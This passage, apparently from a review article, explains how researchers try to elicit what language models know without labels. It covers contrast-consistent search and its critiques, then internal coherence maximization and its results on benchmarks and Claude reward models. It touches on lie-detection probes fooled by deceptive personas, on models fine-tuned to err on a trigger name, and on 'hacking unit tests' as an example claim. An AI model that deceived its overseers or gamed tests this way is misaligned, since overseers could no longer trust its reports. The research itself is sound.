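Examples in real datasets rarely end in "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction. They introduced Alice as an expert whose judgment everyone copies, and stated whether she thought the review was positive or negative, choosing her opinion at random. The prompt then asked what "you" think and ended with one of the two answers. On Chinchilla and the plain T5, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment after a single mention of it. On the instruction-trained T5, the effect became clear only after several repetitions.

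The researchers note in a footnote that the probe could be detecting only whether the word attributed to Alice matches the word at the end of the prompt, not Alice's beliefs. The words match in one version of each question but not in the other, so whether they match has the same structure as the combination in the table above.

In another experiment, the model had to pick the topic of a text from two choices, after three worked examples answered by Alice. The prompt did not give her answer to the test item. In the changed prompt, Alice gave the wrong answer whenever the text was about a company, and the prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company". Half of the test items were about companies. On Chinchilla, nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts, while the method remained accurate on other topics. The two simpler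 methods were mostly unaffected.

Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to finding a probe that follows a character's opinion, but it is also the least robust. The instruction-trained T5 stayed accurate with the changed prompt. On the plain T5, the method mostly detected whether a text was about a company, whether or not the prompt described Alice's politics. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other models and got high accuracy throughout. Even on Chinchilla, a probe could have tracked which word the examples made likely to come next rather than what Alice believes.

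### Random probes and many equally good directions

Fabien Roger, whose work Farquhar and colleagues draw on, had examined the method earlier in 2023 using the code from the original experiments. He tested UnifiedQA and GPT-J on datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. His baseline was untrained probes with random weights. On some easy datasets, these averaged 75%, partly because the evaluation scores each probe in both orientations and keeps the better result. Comparing a trained probe's accuracy with 50% therefore overstates how much the training contributes. Burns replied that the improvement was still large, because going from 75% to 95% removes four fifths of the errors.

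Roger also tested whether the method finds a unique direction. He trained a probe, then another restricted to directions at right angles to the first, and continued until he had twenty. Average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, with one probe for all datasets, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that it might be hard to identify which one represents the model's beliefs.

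Burns interpreted the same result differently. If the true and false statements form two groups that are far apart, many boundaries will separate them, and the resulting probes may all give nearly the same answers. He saw support for this in another of Roger's experiments. When Roger removed the single direction that connects the average true statement to the average false one, even supervised probes fell to chance accuracy. But this often happens with data that have nothing to do with language models, because two groups with the same average are hard to separate with a linear classifier. Accuracy can't settle the disagreement; that would take questions on which the twenty probes give different answers.

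Two other results make the probes look less like measurements of belief. On unseen questions, the loss was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4, and the probe sometimes rated both "Yes" and "No" as true. With GPT-J, adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer sometimes sharply reduced accuracy at the last layer, but had less effect eight layers earlier. However, a single probe trained on all the datasets did nearly as well as a separate probe for each, so the method does find something the tasks share.

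### Statements and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested the method on simpler contrast pairs, each made of a short factual statement and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained probes on LLaMA 30b, a model with 33 billion parameters, and got low losses but accuracies between 50% and 57%. About half of the plain statements and half of the negated ones were true, so a good truth probe would have averaged about 0.5 on each group.

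| Layer | Total loss | Accuracy | Average probability, plain statements | Average probability, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

In the last and fourth-from-last layers, the probes had learned to detect negation. These probes were small neural networks with 100 hidden units, which can use differences between statements and their negations that remain after each group's average is subtracted. A linear probe could hardly have produced 0.968 for one group and 0.035 for the other, because its weighted sum has the same average for both groups after the subtraction. The table therefore provides little evidence about the linear version that Burns and colleagues mostly used, although Levinstein and Herrmann report that they tried a variety of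 methods and settings with no better accuracy.

Probes trained on correct labels also failed to generalize to negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann trained supervised probes on plain statements about topics such as animals and cities, then tested them on plain and negated statements about science. Accuracy at the last layer was 82.6% on the plain statements and 40.8% on the negated ones. Adding the plain science statements and 550 labeled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements only to 52.6%. The probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements but not in negated ones.

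Their theoretical objection is that logical rules can't isolate truth. Every statement is either "true and commonly believed" or "false or not commonly believed", so the probabilities of these two descriptions add to 1, as they do for "true" and "false". The same holds if "commonly believed" is replaced with any other property. Requiring a probe to obey all the laws of probability would exclude some of these alternatives but leave many. Theorem 1 allows a broader set of alternatives, including coin tosses, but covers only the two losses, not all the laws of probability.

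Levinstein and Herrmann add that accurate answers would not show that a probe had found the model's beliefs. They imagine a forecaster whose uncle makes stock predictions that are always wrong. The forecaster predicts well by reversing them, but the reversed predictions aren't what the uncle believes. A probe could likewise get accurate answers from a model's activations without finding what the model believes. They argue that a representation counts as a belief only if the model uses it in its own computation, and neither loss tests for that.

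### Normalizing within clusters

If a distracting feature divides the data into visible groups, researchers can remove its effect by treating the groups separately. Laurito and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. For each question, they average the activations of its two versions. The two answers mostly cancel out, which leaves what the versions have in common, such as the added word.
2. They run a standard clustering algorithm on these averages. It chooses the number of clusters itself.
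3. Within each cluster, they subtract the average of one answer's versions from each of those versions, and do the same for the other answer. They also rescale the results to equal variance.
4. They train a probe on the normalized pairs in the usual way.

In the Banana cluster, the number from the earlier table is always +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". Subtracting each column's average within the cluster leaves zero in both columns, so the probe can no longer use the added word. It can still use whether an answer is true, because the cluster contains both favorable and unfavorable reviews.

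The table gives average accuracy in percent on film reviews with Mistral-7B, for prompts containing random words and prompts containing Alice's opinion.

| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | 53 | 56 |
| The same, normalized within clusters | 77 | 77 |
| Top principal component | 51 | 68 |
| The same, normalized within clusters | 81 | 69 |
| Probe trained on golden labels | 94 | 85 |

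The gains with random words were large, and the pattern held across five other models. Alice's opinion had a weaker effect than in the DeepMind experiments. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the ordinary method's accuracy to near chance, but only a few of the probes had learned to predict her opinion. On some other models, her opinion interfered with the probes.

Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that clustering also requires the average of the two versions to contain no information about truth, which nobody can check without labels. If the average reflected the tone of the review, the algorithm could put all the favorable reviews in one cluster. "Positive" would then be correct for every question in that cluster, and subtracting the cluster's averages would remove truth along with the distraction. The method also can't remove a distraction that doesn't form clusters, and it had almost no effect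 on the differences between the plain, literal and professor prompts.

Another repair identifies which of the two groups is the true one. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang use the logic of conjunctions, which Burns and colleagues had proposed but not tested, to make the method fully unsupervised. A probe that detected the last word of a prompt should fail a test on statements joined by "and", since the last word doesn't depend on whether both statements are true, but a probe that tracked the opinions of a logical character would still pass.

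### Knowledge or a simulated character

Farquhar and colleagues conjecture that consistency-based methods, even more sophisticated ones than contrast-consistent search, will still fail to distinguish a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it simulates. Better methods might ignore trivial features, like the words "Banana" and "Shed". But a character's beliefs can obey the same logical rules as knowledge, so requiring consistency with more rules doesn't separate the two.

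The main reply comes from Burns, who had argued in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* that a model has only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and choose the right one. The experiments with distractions are compatible with this. In the Banana and Alice experiments, plots of Chinchilla's activations still showed the sentiment of the reviews as a secondary grouping, so truth was present but was not the most prominent feature.

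Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people, and it can represent many features. None of the experiments measured how many such features a model has. Roger's twenty directions don't show this either, because they may all give the same answers.

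The conjecture's logical part is sound, but the evidence is mixed for its empirical part, which is that features for characters' beliefs will be salient enough to mislead a probe in practice. The explicit version of the Alice experiment has a simpler explanation, and the implied version worked clearly on only one model. The DeepMind team also tried claims tied to political positions with mistaken beliefs, but the probes were inconsistent and inaccurate and didn't clearly track anyone's beliefs. The team remained confident in the conjecture despite these results.

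Experiments on other probes gave mixed results. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and simple probes could still recover the correct answers. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models prompted to adopt personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing lie-detection probes they tested failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona prompt. This supports the worry that probes may track a character's beliefs, but it doesn't show that consistency methods are especially vulnerable.

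A more basic problem is that it's unclear what counts as the model's own knowledge. Laurito and colleagues ask whether a model's ability to answer a question under any prompt differs from the knowledge it simulates under a particular prompt. A pretrained model learns only to continue text by many different writers, so it may have no point of view that is more its own than that of a character described in a prompt. If so, researchers have to specify whose answers they want, because a consistency rule can't determine that.

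Internal coherence maximization has the same problem. The opinions of a character with a stable outlook would also predict one another, so the labels the method selects depend on which outlook is most predictable to the model.

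## June 2025: how internal coherence maximization labels data

Wen and colleagues introduced internal coherence maximization in June 2025. The pretrained model labels examples by predicting the next word rather than through a probe. A search algorithm looks for the set of labels that the model can most easily infer from one another.

The method needs a pretrained model, a few thousand unlabeled examples, a wording that turns each example into a claim, and a rule for spotting contradictory labels. It labels every example, and researchers can then put the labeled examples in a prompt or fine-tune the model on them. People still choose the wording, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and this choice is the main way they tell the model what they want.

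### How the method scores a set of labels

Each example is a short text. For a math problem, it contains the question, a proposed solution and the words "I think this Claim is", followed by "True" or "False". The algorithm puts the other labeled examples in the prompt before this one and calculates mutual predictability as follows:

P(D) = sum over i of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples)

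Here D is the labeled set, xᵢ is the text of example i, yᵢ is its label, and log is the natural logarithm. P(D) is zero if the model is certain of every label and negative otherwise.

The second quantity counts contradictions:

I(D) = sum over i and j of c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

The function c is 1 when two labels contradict each other and 0 when they don't. The sum covers both orders of every pair, so each contradiction counts twice. The total score combines the two quantities:

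U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

Wen and colleagues started with α = 50. A large α usually gives better labels but can make the search reject too many of them, so they sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30. They based this choice on the speed of the search, without looking at any correct labels.

The rule behind c depends on the task, and its details matter:

- GSM8K is a set of school math problems. Two solutions with different final answers cannot both be true. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, also require solutions with the same final answer to get the same label.
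- Alpaca is a set of user requests, each with two responses to compare. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. Taken literally, this rule allows both to be false, so marking every claim in the dataset false would break no rule. An implementation should require the two labels to differ.
- TruthfulQA asks for labels on several answers to each question. Wen and colleagues describe the rule as the one for math problems, that two different answers cannot both be correct. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the experiments actually used the golden labels. Two answers to a question had to get the same label if their golden labels matched, and opposite labels otherwise.

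The TruthfulQA rule leaks information about the correct labels, so the method is not fully unsupervised on this benchmark. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, and the rule requires the model to mark them all true or all false. A model that knows Rome is a capital therefore also labels Saint Petersburg correctly, even if it knows nothing about that city.

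### A contradictory set can have the best score

The four statements about harmlessness show how the score behaves. Two compare lying with honesty, in both orders, and two compare hacking unit tests with writing correct code. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, and α is 50.

| Labels | Probability of each label | α × P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
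| Exact reverse | 0.8 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| All "True" | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

Among the three sets without contradictions, the correct one scores highest. But labeling everything "True" scores even higher, although it implies both that lying is more harmless than honesty and the reverse. After a long run of "True" labels, a language model assigns high probability to another "True" for reasons unrelated to harmlessness.

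The penalty is too small to prevent this. Each contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points, and with α = 50, so does a drop in a single label's probability from 0.90 to about 0.86. In this example, the correct labels would score higher only if α were below about 18.5. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U alone left many contradictions, so they added a step that repairs them.

### The search

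No computer can try all 2²⁰⁰⁰ ways to label two thousand examples with two possible labels each, so Wen and colleagues build up the labeled set gradually, with a procedure inspired by simulated annealing. This optimization technique sometimes accepts a change for the worse, so that the search does not get stuck early. It becomes less likely to accept such changes as a number called the temperature is lowered over time.

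1. Pick eight examples at random, give them random labels, and repair any contradictions.
2. Lower the temperature according to a fixed schedule.
3. Pick an example.
4. Put the current labeled set into the prompt and give the example whichever label the model considers more probable.
5. Repair any contradictions that the new label causes.
6. Compare the score of the new set with the score of the old one, and accept or reject the change.
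7. Return to step 2 until every example has a label.

The published pseudocode runs for only as many iterations as there are examples. Labeling an example took two to four iterations on average, so the loop has to run longer than the pseudocode specifies.

#### The starting labels

With no starting labels, the model has too little context to understand the task and does little better than guessing. If the search starts from random or zero-shot labels for the whole dataset, it often gets trapped in a poor solution. Wen and colleagues found that about eight random labels work well, because they show the model the format of the task while adding few errors.

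#### The next example

Step 3 can pick an unlabeled example or one that already has a label. If the example is already labeled, step 4 decides its label again in light of everything added since, so the search can correct early mistakes.

When the search picks its next example, unlabeled examples that share a consistency rule with labeled ones get about 100 times the usual weight. Suppose the search has labeled eight of the 2,048 claims in the Alpaca training set, and the eight claims that make the opposite comparisons are still unlabeled. The next pick has about a 28% chance of being one of those eight unlabeled claims, compared with 0.4% under equal weights. This weighting lets the rules affect the labels early in the search.

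#### The repair step

The paper illustrates the repair step with arithmetic. Suppose the labeled set contains "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7", both marked true, and the model then marks "5 + 5 = 10" true as well. The two claims about 5 + 5 contradict each other, so the algorithm lists the consistent ways to label them, such as marking only one of them true. It calculates U for the whole set under each option and keeps the labels that score highest, which here should mark "5 + 5 = 8" false and "5 + 5 = 10" true.

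This happens before the algorithm decides whether to accept the new label. Otherwise, the algorithm could reject a correct label just because it contradicts earlier wrong ones.

In the prose, the algorithm always adopts the best consistent combination, but in the pseudocode it does so only if U rises. In the harmlessness example, the pseudocode's rule would most likely leave the four "True" labels in place, though the step is meant to remove them. Repairing one pair leaves one contradiction, which lowers U by 2 points, so the four labels would then need an average probability above about 0.94 to raise U above −14.3. An implementation that has to guarantee consistent labels should follow the prose.

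#### Accepting or rejecting a label

Let Δ be the new score minus the old one. If Δ is positive, the algorithm keeps the new label. Otherwise, it keeps the label with probability e^(Δ/T), where T is the temperature. At iteration n, the temperature is

T = 10 / (1 + 0.99 × log n)

with a minimum of 0.01, which no realistic search reaches. The table shows how the rule tightens.

| Iteration | Temperature | Chance of accepting a drop of 5 | Chance of accepting a drop of 0.5 |
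|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

The score often drops because P(D) is a sum of negative numbers, and each new label adds another. If the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9 and the other probabilities stay the same, the score falls by 5.3. At a probability of 0.99, it falls by only 0.5. So after the first hundred iterations, the algorithm rejects most labels with a probability of about 0.9 or less and accepts most with a probability close to 1. Shrivastava and colleagues suspected that this makes the search label easy examples before hard ones.

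A less certain label can still enter the set if it makes the others more predictable. With 100 labels already in the set, raising the probability of each from 0.900 to 0.901 adds about 5.6 points, enough to offset the points lost by adding a new label with probability 0.9. The rule therefore favors labels that fit a pattern the rest of the set follows.

### Labeling larger datasets

The search has to fit all the labeled examples into one prompt, and it labels them one at a time. A single example in the data companies use to train assistants can be thousands of words long. In June 2025, Wen and colleagues worked around these limits by using the search to label only 6,000 of nearly 400,000 comparisons. They trained a reward model on those labels, used it to label the rest, and trained the final reward model on the full set.

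The researchers later developed a variant that labels the whole dataset and replaces the long prompt with fine-tuning. An exact equivalent of mutual predictability would require a separate model for each label, fine-tuned on all the others. The variant leaves out a group of labels at a time instead:

1. The pretrained model labels every example without any examples in the prompt.
2. The algorithm resolves contradictions. In each group of examples linked by a consistency rule, it keeps the label with the highest probability and changes the others to agree with it.
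3. It splits the data at random into several parts, called folds, and keeps linked examples in the same fold.
4. For each fold, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on all the other folds, has that copy relabel the fold, and resolves contradictions as before.
5. It merges the new labels, trains the model on all of them, and returns to step 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

With 6,000 examples and ten folds, each copy trains on 5,400 labels and relabels the remaining 600. Each round takes ten training runs, which can run in parallel, while the exact calculation would take 6,000 runs.

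The variant's way of resolving contradictions suits comparisons. If the model gives "A is better than B" a probability of 0.7 of being true and "B is better than A" 0.6, the first stays true and the second becomes false. This method suits math problems less well, because being confident that one answer is false does not determine the labels of the others. For their own experiments, Shrivastava and colleagues chose the solution the model considered most likely to be correct. If the model leaned toward "True" for it, they marked every solution with the same final answer true and the rest false. Otherwise, they marked all the solutions false.

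Unlike the original search, the variant never calculates U and has no α, temperature or acceptance rule. It starts with zero-shot labels for the whole dataset, a starting point that often trapped the original search. If those labels share a systematic mistake, the copies can learn it from the other folds and reproduce it. From the second round on, each copy starts from a model that has already trained on the labels it is about to replace, so the relabeling is no longer an independent check. Restarting each copy from the pretrained model would avoid this.

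### Does mutual predictability answer the 2023 objection?

Farquhar and colleagues objected that many features besides truth satisfy the consistency conditions of contrast-consistent search. Wen and colleagues accept this objection and present mutual predictability as the solution. It does work against arbitrary features, because labels assigned by coin toss would each get a probability of about 0.5, and four of them would score −138.6, like the mixed labels in the table.

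Simple features that the model can recognize are a harder case. Suppose the labels for the film reviews in the DeepMind experiments said that every Banana review is positive and every Shed review is negative. These labels contain no contradictions, and a model could learn the pattern from the examples in its prompt. If it gave each label a probability of 0.99, four labels would score −2, better than the −21.1 for four correct labels at 0.9. Mutual predictability rules out some features, but truth is not necessarily the most predictable of those left.

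The prompt gives the method one advantage over a probe, because the model has learned what "harmless" usually means. Wen and colleagues rely on that meaning to favor the correct labels over the reversed ones.

The score may preserve little of that advantage. In a simplified example, a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "harmless" having its usual meaning and 0.1 to it having the opposite meaning. Under either meaning, a label that matches the meaning has probability 0.95. Four unrelated statements are then labeled either all correctly or all in reverse, and the model predicts each label from the other three. Three reversed labels make the opposite meaning almost certain, so the model gives the fourth reversed label a probability of about 0.949, compared with 0.950 for a correct label. The total mutual predictability is −0.210 for the reversed set and −0.205 for the correct one.

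Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, study a closely related score that would separate the two sets more clearly. The score is the joint probability of all the labels, which is the probability of the first label on its own, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. In the example, its logarithm is −0.31 for the correct set and −2.51 for the reversed one, because the first reversed label has to be predicted before any others can make it look normal. Mutual predictability never includes a label predicted without the others. Qiu and colleagues call mutual predictability a "bidirectional variant" of their score, and point to a similar debate in philosophy about whether beliefs that support each other in both directions are circular.

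The order of the search may partly make up for this weakness. Eight random labels give little evidence of which meaning applies, so the model's usual understanding of the words decides most of the next labels, and later labels build on those. A real model might also follow a reversed rule less confidently than the simplified model does. In both cases, the method depends on the model's initial expectations being right.

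Qiu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They prove that choosing labels with a high joint probability gives the best worst-case guarantee when the model's expectations closely match the process that produces the correct labels. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation to that process, so the supervision comes from pretraining. The proof covers only their own score, because they found the bidirectional one hard or impossible to analyze in the same way. It also doesn't establish what happens on subjects where most human writing repeats the same mistake. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect such simple techniques to bring out superhuman knowledge, because some consistent and prominent human beliefs are wrong.

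Shrivastava and colleagues also tried mutual predictability on activations, looking for consistent labels that a probe trained on some examples can predict on the rest. It did about as well as contrast-consistent search on several datasets, often close to a probe trained on golden labels. They explain that for a probe, mutual predictability also looks for two groups separated by a wide gap, as the confidence loss already does. It therefore offers no new way to tell truth from another prominent feature in activations. In a prompt, the meaning of the words can help with this, but only for concepts that the words suggest to the model. Wen and colleagues confirmed this limit with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, on which their method did no better than guessing.

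## 2025–2026: what models trained on their own coherent labels achieved

On standard benchmarks, models trained on labels from internal coherence maximization came within about one percentage point of models trained on golden labels. The method compared less favorably with careful human labels on a strong model, and it failed when the pretrained model lacked the relevant concept or had the wrong one.

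### Accuracy on three benchmarks

Wen and colleagues had pretrained Llama 3 models mark claims true or false on three benchmarks: GSM8K (solutions to math problems), TruthfulQA (answers to questions about common misconceptions) and Alpaca (comparisons of two responses). They used the model with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and the one with 70 billion for the other two. The model labeled 2,560 claims each for GSM8K and TruthfulQA and 2,048 for Alpaca. They then fine-tuned the same model on those labels and tested it on separate claims.

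For comparison, they fine-tuned the models on golden labels or, for Alpaca, on crowdsourced human labels. They also used GPT-4o's majority answer from ten attempts at each claim as a label. The table gives test accuracy in percent. Its last column is for guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Source of the labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Author's gender |
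|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – | 80.5 |
| Crowdsourced human labels | – | – | 65.5 | – |
| Internal coherence maximization | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| Contrast-consistent search (probe only) | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 | – |

The gaps to golden labels are about 33 of the 2,971 test claims on GSM8K and 11 of the 1,000 on TruthfulQA, both about as large as the margins of error. Without examples or further training, the pretrained models scored 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca, so the training made a large difference.

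The TruthfulQA figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because its consistency rule on that benchmark drew on the golden labels. GPT-4o labeled each claim without that help, which may partly explain why it scored nine points lower. The GSM8K and Alpaca results don't have this problem. On Alpaca, the method beat crowdsourced human labels by 2.5 points, or about 23 of 933 test claims. GPT-4o's labels gave almost the same accuracy as the human labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train GPT-4o limits its ability to judge helpfulness.

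Contrast-consistent search did much worse, even though the researchers used the golden labels to choose its best layer and the better of its two orientations. It scored 53% on Alpaca, barely above guessing. A probe works only if the answer stands out in the activations, and the judgment of which of two long responses is better may be too complicated to stand out.

Benchmarks this well known may appear in the text that a model was pretrained on, so the method could be recovering memorized answers. Wen and colleagues had no access to Llama's pretraining data. They point out that the pretrained models scored close to chance without examples, that the true-or-false format differs from the original one, and that earlier work had found serious leakage in Qwen models but not in Llama. The near-chance scores are weak evidence, because a model can score badly on questions it is able to answer when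 the prompt doesn't make the task clear, and unsupervised elicitation assumes that this is common.

### A task on which the model beats people

Researchers developed the method for situations in which the evaluators know less than the model, and guessing an author's gender tests such a situation. Wen and colleagues collected five judgments for each pair of posts from five native English speakers with extensive reading and writing experience. These annotators were right 60% of the time, while the model trained on its own labels came within a point of the ceiling.

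According to Wen and colleagues, the method elicits abilities such as identifying an author's gender from a post significantly better than training on human labels. A model trained on labels that are wrong 40% of the time learns partly from mistakes, and the method avoids this by ignoring the human labels. The researchers could check the result because the benchmark records who wrote each post. Clues to an author's gender are also spread across a huge amount of ordinary text, and learning them helps a model predict that text. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the method works on questions where human writing contains few clues or misleading ones.

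### A preference the model could not guess

Wen and colleagues also designed a task they expected the method to fail. They invented a personal preference for poems that mention the sun and had the method label comparisons between poems. Its accuracy was no better than chance. They conclude that the method cannot elicit a skill or concept that isn't salient to the pretrained model.

Labels that always favored the poem with the sun would be highly coherent, because a model that had read a hundred such comparisons could easily predict the next one. But the search never produces those hundred comparisons, because it starts from eight random labels and then gives each new example whichever label the model finds more probable. A model asked which poem is better will use its ordinary idea of a good poem, which has little to do with the sun.

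The failure also shows how little control the method gives developers, who can choose only the wording of the claims and the rule for contradictions. If the wording had mentioned the sun, or if the researchers had provided a few correct labels, the model could probably have found the preference. Wen and colleagues say the method still needs human input, such as a task description or a constitution (a written list of principles for the model to follow). They suggest having the model label which of two responses follows a constitution better. People would still have to check that the model interprets the constitution as intended.

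### Why the kind of error matters

A model might do well on its own labels only because it tolerates some wrong ones. To test this, Wen and colleagues compared labels from internal coherence maximization with equally accurate labels whose errors were placed at random. They put each set in the prompt of a pretrained Llama model as examples and measured its accuracy on new claims. The labels from internal coherence maximization gave substantially higher accuracy on every benchmark.

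Wen and colleagues suspect that their labels match the model's own understanding of what is correct. Suppose two sets of 100 labels each contain 20 errors. In the coherent set, the errors fall mostly on claims that the model itself misjudges. In the random set, they also fall on claims that the model easily judges correctly, such as a correct sum marked false. Errors of this kind are evidence that the labels may not represent correctness at all. The errors in the coherent set don't provide this evidence because they agree with the model's own judgments.

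The same explanation implies that the trained model inherits the pretrained model's mistakes. Where the pretrained model is wrong, its labels will tend to be wrong in the same way, so training on them gives the model no reason to change and may make it more confident. This is an inference, because the accuracy figures don't show which test claims each model got wrong. Coherent errors are also harder to spot than random ones because they fit the pattern of the other labels, and the accuracy of a set of labels doesn't show which kind of error it contains.

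Wen and colleagues also tested how much the algorithm depends on its eight starting labels, using TruthfulQA and the smaller Llama model. Random starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs. When all eight were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately, because the search can later relabel early examples. One worry is that the method could settle on the exact reverse of the truth, but eight reversed labels were not enough to cause that, so the meaning the model attached to the words outweighed them. However, the consistency rule leaks information on this benchmark, and the experiment did not test a concept that the model itself has backwards.

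In the second experiment, Wen and colleagues removed the penalty for contradictions. On TruthfulQA, the results were only moderately worse, because the search rarely gave every claim the same label. On Alpaca, it almost always did, which made the labels useless. They conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to the results and that the consistency rule mainly keeps the search from giving every claim the same label. Shrivastava and colleagues later examined which parts of the method the results depend on.

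### Training Claude assistants

In the most ambitious test, Wen and colleagues replaced human labels in the training of a commercial assistant. They ran the test twice, and the second version led them to make more modest claims.

#### The first version, June 2025

The first experiment used data from the production training of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, where much of the team worked. The researchers trained a reward model, based on the older Claude 3 Haiku, on 6,000 comparisons labeled by internal coherence maximization. They trained a second on the human labels for the same data. On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, the unsupervised model scored 75.0% and the human-supervised one 72.2%.

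They then used each reward model to train a pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku by reinforcement learning for 20,000 episodes, each a scored attempt at a task. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of direct comparisons.

Both assistants were far below the quality of a finished product. The public version of Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% of its comparisons against the human-supervised assistant, and Wen and colleagues attribute this to its much longer training on much more data. They also say that basing the reward models on an older model than the assistants was an oversight.

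The researchers compared the assistants' responses using the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had trained one assistant without human labels, but they still relied on an outside evaluator to assess it. The reward model scored the unsupervised assistant's responses higher in 60% of comparisons. This doesn't show that people would prefer those responses or that they were more often correct.

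#### The revised version, January 2026

The revised paper replaced this experiment with one on Claude 4 Sonnet, a much stronger model. The researchers trained a reward model on about 5,000 comparisons labeled by the method. They then trained the assistant for 250,000 episodes, more than twelve times as many as before. They trained the baseline assistant the same way, but with production-grade human labels.

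The two assistants scored equally on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding. The scores again came from a production reward model, so this result has the same limitation as the earlier win.

Wen and colleagues substantially weakened their headline claim when they revised the paper. In the June 2025 abstract, they wrote that both the reward model and the assistant "outperform their human-supervised counterparts". In the revised abstract, they write that the assistant matches its counterpart on average, and they name the areas where it did worse. Their claims about GSM8K, TruthfulQA, Alpaca and tasks beyond human ability stayed essentially the same. The second experiment used a different model and a different amount of data, so it doesn't refute the first, but it is the better guide to current practice because the model is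 stronger and the training longer.

#### A less favorable comparison of reward models

An appendix to the revised paper compares reward models on RewardBench for two model sizes and two amounts of data. The table gives the average accuracy of those trained without human labels.

| Base model | 512 comparisons | About 5,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.79 |

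Accuracy rose with model size and the amount of data. Unlabeled data is cheap, so it is fair to compare many unlabeled examples with a few that people have labeled. In this comparison, 5,000 examples that the model labeled itself gave better results than 512 human-labeled ones, by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Compared with training on thousands of human labels, the unsupervised method did slightly better on Claude 3.5 Haiku and worse on Claude 4 Sonnet. Much of the difference came from two hard sets of comparisons, one about chat and one about math. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on these, but the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels scored 0.66.

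The stronger of these two models gained more from good human labels, which is awkward for the argument that stronger models will need human labels less, although two models are too few to show a trend. Wen and colleagues reply that the method is limited by what a model already knows, so good external labels will understandably win on some tasks, especially in areas such as mathematical reasoning. They still expect the method to win once models are far better than people at a task. Their point about the method's limit is supported by the theory of Qiu and colleagues, in which the supervision comes from what the model learned during pretraining. Whether their prediction is right depends on how quickly models' knowledge outgrows the quality of the labels that people can supply.

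A less accurate reward model produced an equally good assistant, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reward models that score each step of a solution. These models, trained without step labels or checked final answers, were competitive with ones trained on expert annotations, and the paper concludes that a reward model's accuracy is an incomplete guide to its usefulness in training. The weaker math and coding results may also matter less in practice, because developers can often check answers in those areas with a program.

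### Moral judgments

Other researchers have since applied the method to questions on which people disagree. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) asked whether pretrained models already hold moral concepts that the method can bring out. They used four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: two versions of Llama 3.1, one of Mistral and one of OLMo 2.

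The first dataset was a sample of 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on everyday situations. A typical item is the claim that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. The method labeled at least 81% of the items correctly with every model. It was more accurate than the same models without examples, and than chat versions of the models with or without examples. Without examples, the smallest Llama model was only slightly better than guessing.

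The second dataset, ETHICS, contains short scenarios grouped by type of moral reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the method labeled the scenarios, for the types where Alizadeh and colleagues give exact figures.

| Type of judgment | Model | Pretrained model without examples | Internal coherence maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
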